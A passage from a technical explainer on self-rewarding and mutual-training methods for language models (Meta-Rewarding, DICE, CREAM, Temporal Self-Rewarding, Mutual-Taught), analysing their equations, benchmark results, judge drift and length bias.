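| Length-controlled win rate, self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
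| Length-controlled win rate, Meta-Rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Judge's agreement with GPT-4, self-rewarding | 61.7% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| Judge's agreement with GPT-4, Meta-Rewarding | 61.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| Judge's agreement with people, self-rewarding | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Judge's agreement with people, Meta-Rewarding | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |

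Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 22.9 percent before any of this training, so Meta-Rewarding raised it by 16.5 points in total. Answers grew only slightly, from 1,943 to 2,003 characters. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 harder prompts, Meta-Rewarding scored 29.1 percent and self-rewarding scored 27.3 percent, but each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Mathematics improved only slightly, as in the original experiments.

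The comparison with self-rewarding is uneven because both methods could use the same length rule but ran with different values of $\rho$. According to the training details in the preprint of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, self-rewarding used $\rho = 0$ until iteration 4 and then 0.1, while Meta-Rewarding used 0.32 in iterations 2 and 3 and 0.4 in iteration 4. Raising $\rho$ to 0.3 in self-rewarding's last iteration gave 35.8 percent, so the final setting alone doesn't explain the difference in results. The settings in the earlier iterations might explain part of it.

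It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better grading. Each iteration trains on labels from the previous iteration's judge. After iteration 2, Meta-Rewarding's judge agreed with GPT-4 6.7 points more often than the self-rewarding judge did, its largest lead in agreement. But in iteration 3, Meta-Rewarding's lead in win rate shrank from 2.3 points to 0.6. By the end, the two judges agreed with GPT-4 equally often, although only Meta-Rewarding's judge had trained on judgement pairs.

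The judge's agreement with people rose to 66.6 percent in iteration 2, then fell back to its starting level. The test used only 190 prompts, so differences of two or three points may be noise. The researchers suggest that the later drop reflects distribution shift, because the answers the judge grades in training look less and less like the human-written answers in the test.

When the researchers replaced the model's own grades with scores from Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, the first iteration reached 24.6 percent instead of 27.9 percent. They suspect that Starling's preference for long answers caused the drop. Shi and colleagues have since compared Meta-Rewarding with their own training loop, which uses a separate reward model.

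### How the judge drifted

When the meta-judge compared two judgements that gave different scores, it chose the one that gave the higher score 63.0 percent of the time in iteration 1 and 97.7 percent in iteration 2, after one round of training. Its position bias also grew, as it chose the first-placed judgement in 43.9 percent of comparisons in iteration 1 and 68.1 percent in iteration 2. When both judgements gave the same score, it chose the first-placed one 47.8 percent of the time in iteration 1 and 87.8 percent in iteration 2.

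Suppose two judgements give the same answer 3 and 5 points, and the meta-judge picks the 5. DPO then makes the higher-scoring judgement more likely. Over thousands of prompts, the meta-judge's preference for high scores trains the judge to score everything higher, because each pair of judgements concerns a single answer and doesn't measure whether the judge can tell good answers from bad ones. The meta-judge also shares its parameters with the judge, so training one changes the other.

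The judge's mean score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 in two iterations. With most answers near the maximum, the scores separated them less well. The prompt allows only whole points, but the judge also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, which at least allowed finer distinctions near the top of the scale.

Researchers call this kind of change *drift* because what the judge rewards gradually moves away from what people intended. In response, Meta-Rewarding trained the judge only in iterations 1 and 2. Iterations 3 and 4 trained only on answer pairs, so the grading again changed only as a side effect. The researchers report that they could not remove the position bias and that it prevented further progress in iteration 3. The meta-judge, which supplied the judge's labels, had no labels from outside the model.

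### DICE reads the reward from the model's probabilities

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, replace written grades, which often tie, with the reward that DPO expresses through the policy, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Their method, DICE, gives an answer a high *implicit reward* if DPO made it much more likely than it was before. The model doesn't have to write a justification or understand a grading prompt, and exact ties are very rare. But the method only works on a model that has already trained on preference pairs from another source. Chen and colleagues used Zephyr 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B, which had both trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which another AI model had rated the answers.

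In each round, the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest rewards form a pair for DPO. Rewards in the next round come from comparing the new policy with the previous one, so only the first round's reward comes entirely from outside labels. Later rewards partly reflect what the model learned in earlier rounds.

This reward favours length even more clearly than written grades do. In the first round, chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each character:

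$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length. They search for the $\alpha$ that makes chosen and rejected answers equally long on average. For Zephyr this was 0.023, which reduced the difference to −21 characters. Suppose an answer of 2,000 characters has a reward of 60 and one of 1,000 characters has a reward of 45. The penalties are 46 and 23, so the shorter answer now wins by 22 to 14.

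One round of training on only self-generated pairs raised Zephyr's length-controlled win rate from 12.7 to 18.9 percent with the penalty, but only to 13.3 percent without it. Doubling the penalty gave a win rate of 14.4 percent and answers that averaged just 876 characters, so a penalty that is too strong can evidently be almost as ineffective as none.

DICE also mixes some of the original UltraFeedback pairs into each round, so that errors in the implicit reward don't overwrite what the model learned earlier. The best share of old pairs was half for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama 3. Without old pairs, the best win rate was 1.8 points lower for Zephyr and 0.6 points lower for Llama 3.

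Chen and colleagues compared DICE with a version of self-rewarding in which the model grades its answers through the usual prompt, without training on grading examples. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model and scoring method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, DICE | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr 7B, written grades | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
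| Llama 3 8B, DICE | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, written grades | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |

DICE added eight to nine points in two rounds and then lost most of them in the third. Training on written grades produced smaller gains, and in the third round Llama 3 fell below its starting point. Both kinds of scorer failed at about the same time, so the choice of scorer probably doesn't fully explain the decline. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts in every round and suspect that fresh prompts would have reduced the decline, though they didn't test this. They describe continued improvement over many rounds as an open problem.

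Training on fresh answers helped at first. When Chen and colleagues kept training Zephyr on the original pairs instead, its win rate rose to 13.4 percent and then fell to 5.0 percent in the second round.

They also measured the quality of the labels. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8 percent of the time, compared with 62.4 percent for a separate reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback data and 65.6 percent for another trained on 555,000 comparisons. However, the 500 pairs came from DICE's own training set, which contains the answers it scored highest and lowest, so the implicit reward's scores for the two answers in each pair were unusually far apart. This probably raised its agreement rate.

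### CREAM trusts labels less when two models disagree

Since DPO ignores how far apart two scores are, it can train on an arbitrary choice between equally good answers as if one were clearly better. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tries to detect such choices by comparing the model's ranking of the answers with the previous version's. If two answers are about equally good, small changes in the model should often reverse their order.

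CREAM also uses an implicit reward, measured against the initial model, because Wang and colleagues found that models with about 7 billion parameters graded poorly through a prompt. The current model writes five answers, and then the current and previous models each rank all five. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well the rankings match:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad C = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}.$$

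Suppose the current model ranks the answers A, B, C, D, E and the previous one ranks them B, A, C, D, E. Of the ten possible pairs, nine are in the same order and one is reversed. Then $\tau$ is 0.8 and the consistency $C$ is 0.9, which is simply the share of pairs on which the two models agree. The training loss mixes the original label with its reverse:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+ \succ y^-) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^- \succ y^+).$$

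Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two answers. Here, widening the gap stops helping once the model's implied probability that the chosen answer $y^+$ is better reaches $C$ (90 percent when $C = 0.9$).

CREAM averages $C$ over all prompts in a round and applies the same value to every pair. When disagreement is common, this makes the model less confident about every pair, but it doesn't single out the doubtful ones.

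Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on questions from five benchmarks of science, common sense and school mathematics, using the questions without their answers. Their self-rewarding baseline used the implicit reward too, so it differs from Yuan and colleagues' recipe. The table gives average accuracy on the benchmarks' test questions over five rounds:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
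|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

Self-rewarding training peaked after one round and ended 11.7 points below its starting point. Reinforcement learning without labels can show a similar sharp, late fall. CREAM peaked after three rounds and then lost about one point, so it made the decline much slower but did not prevent it.

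The weaker Llama 2 gained far less from CREAM. Over two rounds, self-rewarding reduced its accuracy from 49.4 to 40.1 percent, while CREAM raised it to 50.5 percent. Wang and colleagues also labelled pairs with an outside reward model that had access to the correct answers. Llama 2 reached 59.4 percent with those labels, so CREAM mainly prevented the loss of accuracy and couldn't make up for the model's poor judgments. Llama 3 reached 82.1 percent after two rounds with the outside labels, slightly less than with CREAM.

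To test whether any softening of the labels would have worked as well, Wang and colleagues replaced the measured $C$ with a fixed value chosen by trial and error. After two rounds, Llama 2 reached 50.0 percent, almost as high as with the measured value. Llama 3 reached 81.3 percent, compared with 83.4 with the measured value. Measuring agreement clearly helped Llama 3, the stronger model, while Llama 2 benefited mostly from not treating its own labels as certain.

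Successive models can also agree on wrong rankings. In the second round, CREAM's two models agreed on 92 percent of pairs, compared with 46 percent in ordinary self-rewarding. CREAM's rankings were correct at most about 70 percent of the time, so the two models must have shared many mistakes. Comparing a model with the previous version can reveal unstable preferences, but it is a poor way to detect a bias that both versions have.

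Wang and colleagues report two different values of $C$ for the first round, 0.39 in one table and 0.73 in another. At 0.39, the reversed label would count for more than the original, so training would favour the answer that the model had ranked last. They consider 0.39 acceptable, although the method is meant only to soften labels.

### Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the two answers apart

Even correct labels become less useful if the chosen and rejected answers are nearly the same. Yuan and colleagues' two almost identical lists of photography tips are an extreme example. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* measured this over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o-mini as an independent grader. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its initial size, and the model's internal representations of the two became more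 similar.

The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this slows learning:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. The last bracket contains the direction that makes $y_w$ more likely minus the direction that makes $y_l$ more likely. If the answers are nearly the same, so are the two directions, and they cancel. The researchers prove that the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the two internal representations. Their proof treats answers as points in a continuous space, which text is not, so it explains the tendency better than it guarantees it. A vanishing gradient would also account for gains that level off, but not for a model that gets worse, as in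 the third round of DICE.

The remedy is to take the two answers from different versions of the model. Each round has two phases:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers, and the current model grades all fourteen.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
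4. The future model writes seven more answers, which the current model grades. If the best of them beats the chosen answer, it takes its place. The rejected answer stays the same.
5. The researchers discard the future model and train the current one on the improved pairs.

Suppose the current model's answers all score between 4.0 and 4.6. Ordinary self-rewarding would pair the best with the worst, a difference of 0.6. Replacing the worst with the initial model's worst answer, which scores 2.5, raises the difference to 2.1. Also replacing the best with a future answer that scores 4.8 raises it to 2.3. Because the scale ends at 5, older answers can increase the difference much more than newer ones.

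The results fit this. Because every round requires two DPO runs, the researchers compared two rounds of their method with four rounds of self-rewarding. All figures are for Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Rounds | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| With past answers only | 4 | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| With past and future answers | 2 | 29.4% | 27.9% |

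Past answers account for nearly all of the gain in the ordinary win rate and almost three-quarters of the length-controlled gain. They also take little compute because they need no temporary model.

This success is a little surprising given Chen and colleagues' argument for training on fresh answers. DPO lowers the probability only of answers that appear in its pairs, so if the current model has developed a bad habit that the initial model lacked, rejecting the initial model's answers won't correct it. Temporal Self-Rewarding avoids part of this problem because it still rejects the current model's worst answer when that answer scores lowest. But it relies on the current judge to detect the habit, and a judge that shares the habit may score such answers highly.

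The benefit varied between models. The length-controlled win rate rose from 21.5 percent with self-rewarding to 34.0 percent with the temporal version for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 25.5 to 30.6 percent for Mistral 7B. The difference was only 3.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.04 points for Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers acknowledge that their method amplifies an improvement that self-rewarding already produces, so it can't help where self-rewarding fails completely. On GSM8K, the 8B model scored 56.3 percent with the temporal version, compared with 55.0 percent with self-rewarding and 53.0 percent at the start.

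The researchers also replaced the model's own grades with those of Auto-J, a separate judge model that stayed frozen. With the 13-billion-parameter version of Auto-J, the best win rate rose from 19.7 to 28.9 percent for self-rewarding and from 29.4 to 35.4 percent for the temporal method. The best length-controlled win rate rose only from 19.9 to 21.4 percent for self-rewarding and fell from 27.9 to 26.6 percent for the temporal method. Longer answers therefore probably explain much of the frozen judge's apparent advantage.

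## Updating a separate reward model from the policy's old and new answers

In self-rewarding training, the judge and the policy share parameters, so updating one also changes the other. Mutual-Taught, a method from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, keeps the reward model separate and retrains it between policy updates. Shi and colleagues create its training labels by assuming that if the policy has just improved, its new answer to a prompt is better than its previous version's answer. This requires no human labeling, but a label is wrong whenever the older answer is better.

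### One cycle of Mutual-Taught

The loop starts with two existing models of 8 billion parameters each. The policy is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the reward model is FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, one of the strongest of its size at the time. Shi and colleagues split about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts into three parts, two for training the policy and one for the reward model. One cycle works like this:

1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt in the first part.
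2. The reward model scores them. The shortest answer with an above-average score becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO trains the policy on these pairs.
4. The old and new policies each answer the prompts in the reward model's part. The new policy's answer becomes the chosen one, and the old policy's answer becomes the rejected one.
5. A filter removes some of these pairs. The reward model trains on the rest, mixed with the pairs from step 2.
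6. The updated reward model ranks the policy's answers to the remaining prompts, and the policy trains again.

The policy update is ordinary DPO, with the previous policy $\pi_{t-1}$ as the reference model. If $h(x,y)$ stands for an answer's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{t-1})$, the objective is

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log \sigma\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

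Scores from the previous reward model $r_{t-1}$ determine which answers become the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Suppose five answers score 2.1, 1.9, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The first two are above the average of 1.3, so either could be $y_w$. If the second is shorter, it becomes $y_w$, and the answer that scored 0.4 becomes $y_l$.

The reward model then trains with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, but on one answer from each policy:

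$$r_t = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_t) - r(x,y_{t-1})\big)\right],$$

where $y_t$ comes from the new policy and $y_{t-1}$ from the old one. Suppose the old policy answers the question about the sticking door with "Wood swells. Plane the edge.", and the new policy explains how to find where the door rubs. If the reward model scores these answers at 1.0 and 0.8, it gives the new answer a 45 percent chance of being better. The loss is −ln 0.45, or about 0.80, and the update raises the new answer's score and lowers the old one's. The label depends only on which policy wrote which answer. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* also pairs answers from different versions of a model, but there the current judge grades them first, and the pairs train the policy.

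Shi and colleagues start every reward-model update from the original FsfairX model to avoid overfitting to prompts that the loop reuses. Restarting also stops errors from building up in the reward model's parameters, although errors can still reach the next version through the policy's answers. The policy continues from its previous version.

The self-labelled pairs from step 2 get their labels from the base reward model. They help the updated model retain what it had already learned, much like the older data that *DeepSeekMath* mixes in. The paper is slightly unclear about which prompts the mixture uses. The mixture takes pairs from the "first and third" parts, but one passage lists the reward model's prompts second and the algorithm lists them last.

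### What the order of two answers can teach

Treating later behaviour as better is an older idea than language-model training. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, recorded simulated robots at regular points while they learned to move. They ranked the recordings only by time and trained a reward function on that ranking. On most tasks, robots trained with this reward did about as well as those trained with a reward learned from the true ranking. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, used answers from earlier checkpoints in the same way to train a model that writes grading criteria.

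Some of the labels can be wrong. In one of the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues' method tolerated errors in about 15 percent of pairs. When they trained on people's rankings of Atari games, which were 63 to 88 percent accurate, their method still outperformed the best recorded play in five of eight games. But the robots in the time-based experiment had trained on the true reward, so they really were improving. In Mutual-Taught, the policy trains on the reward model's scores, so its later answers are better only to the extent that those scores were right.

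Suppose every answer to a prompt is either brief or detailed. The old policy writes a detailed answer 40 percent of the time, and the new policy does so 70 percent of the time. The new answer is detailed and the old one brief in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of pairs, and the reverse is true in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 percent. Among the pairs that differ, the detailed answer therefore gets the "better" label 78 percent of the time, and the reward model learns to score it about 1.25 points higher. The arithmetic would be the same if the two kinds were answers with and without an apology.

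In general, with unlimited data and no filter, the best solution to the reward model's objective is

$$r_t(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The reward model learns to prefer whatever the policy now writes more often than before. Apart from the factor $\beta$, this is DPO's implicit reward.

The policy's changes came from the old reward model. If the policy update also reached the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, $\pi_t$ would be $\pi_{t-1}$ multiplied by $e^{r_{t-1}/\beta}$ and rescaled. Substituting this into the formula gives $r_t = r_{t-1}/\beta$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The new reward model would then rank all answers to a prompt as the old one did, but with larger gaps between the scores. Shi and colleagues do not derive this result, but it follows from an idealized version of their two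 updates.

Any real improvement in the reward model's rankings must therefore come from the ways actual training differs from this ideal. Averaging is one plausible source. Suppose the reward model usually prefers clear explanations but misjudges some prompts at random. A policy trained on 20,000 prompts can learn the general preference, because the random mistakes don't all favor the same kind of answer. On a new prompt, it may write a clear explanation that the old reward model underrates, and the new label corrects the mistake. This works only because the policy and the reward model train on different prompts, or at least the policy doesn't memorize the mistakes.

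Averaging cannot remove a consistent mistake. If the old reward model always gives extra points for apologies, the policy learns to apologize more, and its new, more apologetic answers are then labeled as better than its old ones. Updating the reward model on these pairs reinforces the mistake instead of correcting it.

A bias toward longer answers could enter the reward model in the same way. If the policy's answers get longer, the new pairs train the reward model to prefer longer answers. The rule that favours shorter answers doesn't prevent this, because it applies when the reward model ranks several answers from one policy, and each old or new answer in step 4 is a single sample.

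### Choosing which version of the policy to keep

DPO can make a policy worse if it runs for too long, so Shi and colleagues save the policy every 50 steps. One pass through 20,000 prompts in batches of 128 takes about 156 steps, which leaves three or four versions to choose from. Each saved version answers 2,000 validation prompts, and the current reward model compares these answers with the previous policy's. The version that wins most often becomes the new policy if it wins at least 60 percent of the time. Otherwise, the loop stops and keeps the previous policy.

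Suppose three saved versions win on 1,180, 1,290 and 1,254 of the 2,000 prompts, or 59.0, 64.5 and 62.7 percent. The second version has the highest win rate, so it continues to the next step. If the first version had been the best, the loop would have stopped.

This test uses the same reward model whose rankings trained the policy. A high win rate confirms that DPO raised the reward model's scores, but it is weak evidence that people would prefer the new answers. Yuan and colleagues used an outside model, Claude 2, for the equivalent choice in their self-rewarding experiment. In Mutual-Taught, the old reward model's scores are the only evidence that the new policy is better, and the next reward model trains on labels based on that assumption.

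Even if the policy really improved, many labels would be wrong. A policy that beats its predecessor on 64.5 percent of prompts loses on the other 35.5 percent, but the basic rule labels the new answer as better on every prompt. The method therefore includes a second safeguard.

### Filtering the pairs

The filter removes a pair if the old reward model's scores strongly contradict its label. Let $\Delta$ be the old reward model's score for the new answer minus its score for the old answer, and let $\epsilon$ be the standard deviation of its scores for the old policy's answers. The filter removes pairs with $\Delta$ below $-\epsilon$.

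If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the rule drops a pair whose new answer scores 0.7 lower than the old one. It keeps a pair whose new answer scores 0.2 lower, and still labels the new answer as better. Shi and colleagues compare this rule with two alternatives. One keeps a pair only if the new answer scores higher by at least $\epsilon$. The other keeps every pair but labels the higher-scoring answer as better, whichever policy wrote it.

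| New score minus old score | Weight in the first update | Filter in Mutual-Taught | Keep only clear wins | Relabel by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | 0.29 | new answer better | new answer better | new answer better |
| +0.2 | 0.45 | new answer better | dropped | new answer better |
| −0.2 | 0.55 | new answer better | dropped | old answer better |
| −0.7 | 0.67 | dropped | dropped | old answer better |

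If the new answer is labelled as better, the weight $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ determines how strongly the pair changes the two scores. This weight is largest for the pairs whose labels most contradict the old reward model.

Only the pair at −0.2 can directly reverse one of the old reward model's rankings. Both alternatives train on labels that match the old model's rankings, which mostly makes it more confident in them. Mutual-Taught keeps pairs whose labels mildly contradict the old rankings, so training can reverse a ranking where the two scores were close. In some of these pairs, the old ranking was right and the new answer is worse, so the filter lets in some wrong labels along with the useful corrections.

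The paper describes the filter in different ways. The main text first defines "high-confidence" pairs as those whose scores differ by at least $\epsilon$ in either direction, then says that the filter removes only the strongly negative ones. The algorithm discards any pair that does not "satisfy the margin threshold", which seems to exclude the pair at −0.2 as well. According to an appendix, the final method uses the rule in the table. The main text also describes mildly contradicted pairs as slightly noisy data that prevent overfitting, while the appendix says they carry the information that corrects the reward model.

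Shi and colleagues report that the two alternative filters lowered the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.5 and 0.7 points and raised the reward model's benchmark score by 0.1 and 0.3 points. Differences this small on 805 AlpacaEval prompts could easily be noise. The argument for keeping contradicted pairs is sensible, but this experiment barely tests it.

The filter also removes pairs that could correct the old reward model's most confident mistakes. Suppose that model adds 0.7 points for an apology. If the old policy's answer apologizes and the new policy's otherwise equal answer doesn't, the score difference is −0.7 and the filter drops the pair. If only the new answer apologizes, the difference is +0.7 and the filter keeps the pair.

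The threshold depends on how much scores vary from prompt to prompt, which makes it a questionable measure of confidence, although Shi and colleagues describe it as adjusting to the reward model's uncertainty. The reward model's training loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so the model can score all answers to one prompt higher than all answers to another. Such differences would widen the threshold without making any single comparison less certain.

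### Does the expectation-maximization argument hold?

Shi and colleagues present Mutual-Taught as a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting a statistical model when part of the data is hidden. EM alternates between estimating the hidden part using the current parameters and adjusting the parameters to fit that estimate. No cycle lowers the likelihood of the observed data.

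In Mutual-Taught, the hidden part is $\pi^*$, an ideal distribution of answers that perfectly reflects human preferences. The policy update plays the role of the first step, and the reward-model update plays the role of the second. Shi and colleagues state a theorem that the expected reward $R$ never falls from one cycle to the next:

$$R(\pi_t, r_t) \;\geq\; R(\pi_t, r_{t-1}) \;\geq\; R(\pi_{t-1}, r_{t-1}).$$

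The theorem assumes that both updates find the exact optimum, which a single pass of neural-network training doesn't guarantee. It also assumes that the pseudo-labels are unbiased, so that on average they reflect $\pi^*$. This second assumption takes for granted most of what needs to be shown. The pairs come from the old and new policies, and it is an open question whether preferring one policy's answers to the other's moves the reward model closer to what people want.

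The remaining problems are in the proof and follow from the definitions, though Shi and colleagues do not discuss them. The right-hand inequality requires the new policy's average score to be at least as high as the old one's. Checkpoint selection is supposed to ensure this, but it measures only how often the new policy wins, not by how much. A policy that wins on 60 percent of prompts by 0.1 points and loses on the other 40 percent by 0.5 passes the threshold, even though its average score falls by 0.14.

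The left-hand inequality is a more serious problem because it requires the new reward model to give the new policy's answers a higher average score than the old reward model did, and the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't ensure that. Suppose the old reward model scores the new and old answers at 1.2 and 0.4, and the updated one scores them at 0.2 and −0.8. The gap has grown from 0.8 to 1.0, so the loss falls from 0.37 to 0.31 and the updated model fits the label better. But the new answer's score has dropped by one point. Adding two points to all of the updated model's scores would turn that drop into a rise without changing any preference, so a rise or fall in $R$ has no meaning by itself.

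One could fix the zero point, for instance by subtracting the old policy's average score. $R$ would then measure how much higher the reward model scores the new policy than the old one. $R$ could still rise when the new policy is not actually better.

Mutual-Taught also lacks the fixed data that EM's guarantee depends on. EM fits the same observations in every cycle, whereas Mutual-Taught has no fixed human judgments to fit after the start, because the models in the loop produce both the answers and their labels. The comparison with EM reasonably explains why the method alternates between two updates, but experiments are needed to show whether those updates help.

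### A better reward model, mainly on reasoning

The experiments tested the reward model separately from the policy. RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, measures how often a reward model gives that answer the higher score. Shi and colleagues report these results:

| Reward model | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
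| Original FsfairX | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| After one update | 98.3 | 63.9 | 85.1 | 95.8 | 85.8 |
| After two updates | 98.2 | 66.3 | 87.8 | 95.7 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 96.1 | 76.1 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |

The average rose by 2.3 points, to about the level of GPT-4o, now an old model. Reasoning rose by 9.3 points, which accounts for the whole increase. Of the other categories, chat fell by 1.2 points, harder chat rose by 1.2, and safety ended where it started. All three were lower after the first update.

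Shi and colleagues suggest that comparing the policy's old and new answers produced better training data for reasoning because the policy was already stronger at it. Their results on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, make this explanation less convincing. The policy's accuracy fell from 75.2 to 70.7 percent during training, so at least one update lowered it. Of the problems that only one version solved, either the one before that update or the one after, the older version solved more. If the training prompts included similar problems, the rule that newer answers are better would have been wrong more often than right on pairs with only one correct answer, at least before filtering.

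The reward model may still have learned something useful about reasoning, since RewardBench covers other tasks and the filter removes some bad labels. But nearly all the improvement came in one update and then stopped, which is also consistent with the reward model having learned a feature of the better answers in this benchmark, such as their format. Shi and colleagues attribute the policy's decline in mathematics to the UltraFeedback prompts. Iterative DPO with the frozen reward model lowered GSM8K accuracy slightly more, to 69.7 percent, so updating the reward model probably didn't cause the decline.

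RewardBench's answers don't come from the policy in the loop, so it is an indirect test of whether the updates reduce distribution shift. For a more direct test, the final policy answered 2,000 new UltraFeedback prompts, each reward model picked the best answer, and GPT-4 compared the picks. Shi and colleagues give these results:

| Comparison | Newer reward model wins | Tie | Older reward model wins |
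|---|---|---|---|
| First update against original | 60.7% | 27.6% | 11.7% |
| Second update against original | 67.3% | 20.5% | 12.2% |
| Second update against first | 57.1% | 35.5% | 7.4% |

This is the strongest evidence that the new reward models are better at ranking the current policy's answers. GPT-4 didn't help label their training pairs, and the differences are far too large to be due to chance. The differences might still partly reflect a shared preference for longer answers, because the comparison didn't control for length.

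The updated reward models also helped a different policy. Shi and colleagues used each one to rank training answers for a single round of DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2:

| Reward model used to train Mistral 7B | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.4% | 15.8% |
| Original FsfairX | 42.0% | 42.8% |
| After one update | 45.5% | 45.0% |
| After two updates | 46.8% | 51.0% |

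The two reward model updates added 4.8 points to Mistral's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, so the reward model had learned more than patterns specific to one Llama policy. The original reward model accounted for most of the gain over the untrained Mistral model, adding 22.6 points.

The second update raised the ordinary win rate by 6.0 points but the length-controlled rate by only 1.3, a gap that may reflect longer answers. According to the algorithm, this reward model had trained on pairs from the policy's second update, when the policy's average AlpacaEval answer grew from 1,943 to 2,177 characters. If the preferred answers in those pairs tended to be longer, they could have taught the reward model to favour length. The lengths of Mistral's answers would help settle this, but Shi and colleagues do not report them.

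The Llama policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 54.1 percent, compared with 47.2 percent for iterative DPO with the original reward model. Only the first update to the reward model contributed to this result, because the second takes place after the policy has finished training.

### Which parts of the method matter

When Shi and colleagues trained the reward model only on the self-labelled pairs instead of the full mixture, the policy's score fell by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 3.5 points on Arena-Hard. The reward model still scored about as well on RewardBench. A benchmark of fixed answers can therefore miss differences that matter for training a policy.

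Using only pairs of old and new answers hurt the policy less but slightly lowered the reward model's score. Shi and colleagues conclude that the self-labelled pairs preserve existing knowledge, while the old-and-new pairs teach the reward model about the policy's improved answers. This is the best evidence that old and new answers contain a useful signal. They do not say whether they kept the number of pairs equal, so the mixture may also have helped simply by providing more data.

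The two safeguards mattered less. Shi and colleagues removed each one and then both, and no score fell by more than 2.1 points. Choosing the best checkpoint helped the policy more than filtering did, but the two had similarly small effects on the reward model. The loop evidently doesn't depend heavily on either safeguard, at least over two policy updates.

### Running the loop for longer

Both models improved further in a second round on the same prompts. For this round, Shi and colleagues used the first-round models to generate and rank new training data, then trained fresh copies of the original policy and reward model on it. The second round shows that the loop can produce better data, but it does not show that the same two models can keep training each other without a restart.

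Another experiment tested more updates in a row. The researchers divided the 40,000 prompts used for the policy into four parts and ran four iterations, with these results:

| Iteration | Win rate according to the previous reward model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 23.1% | – |
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% | +11.6 |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% | +6.3 |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% | +3.9 |
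| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% | −4.6 |

The 60 percent threshold correctly rejected the fourth policy. But one run is little evidence for the exact threshold, especially since Shi and colleagues chose it with reference to the first iteration's 63.5 percent. The win rates are also a poor measure of the size of the gains, since the largest improvement on AlpacaEval came in the first iteration, which had a lower win rate than the next two.

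Dividing the prompts differently also had a large effect. The best of these four policies scored 9.2 points below the main experiment's final policy, which had trained on the same 40,000 prompts in two larger updates. Shi and colleagues do not explain the difference. More frequent updates should keep the reward model closer to the policy, but each update then uses fewer new pairs.

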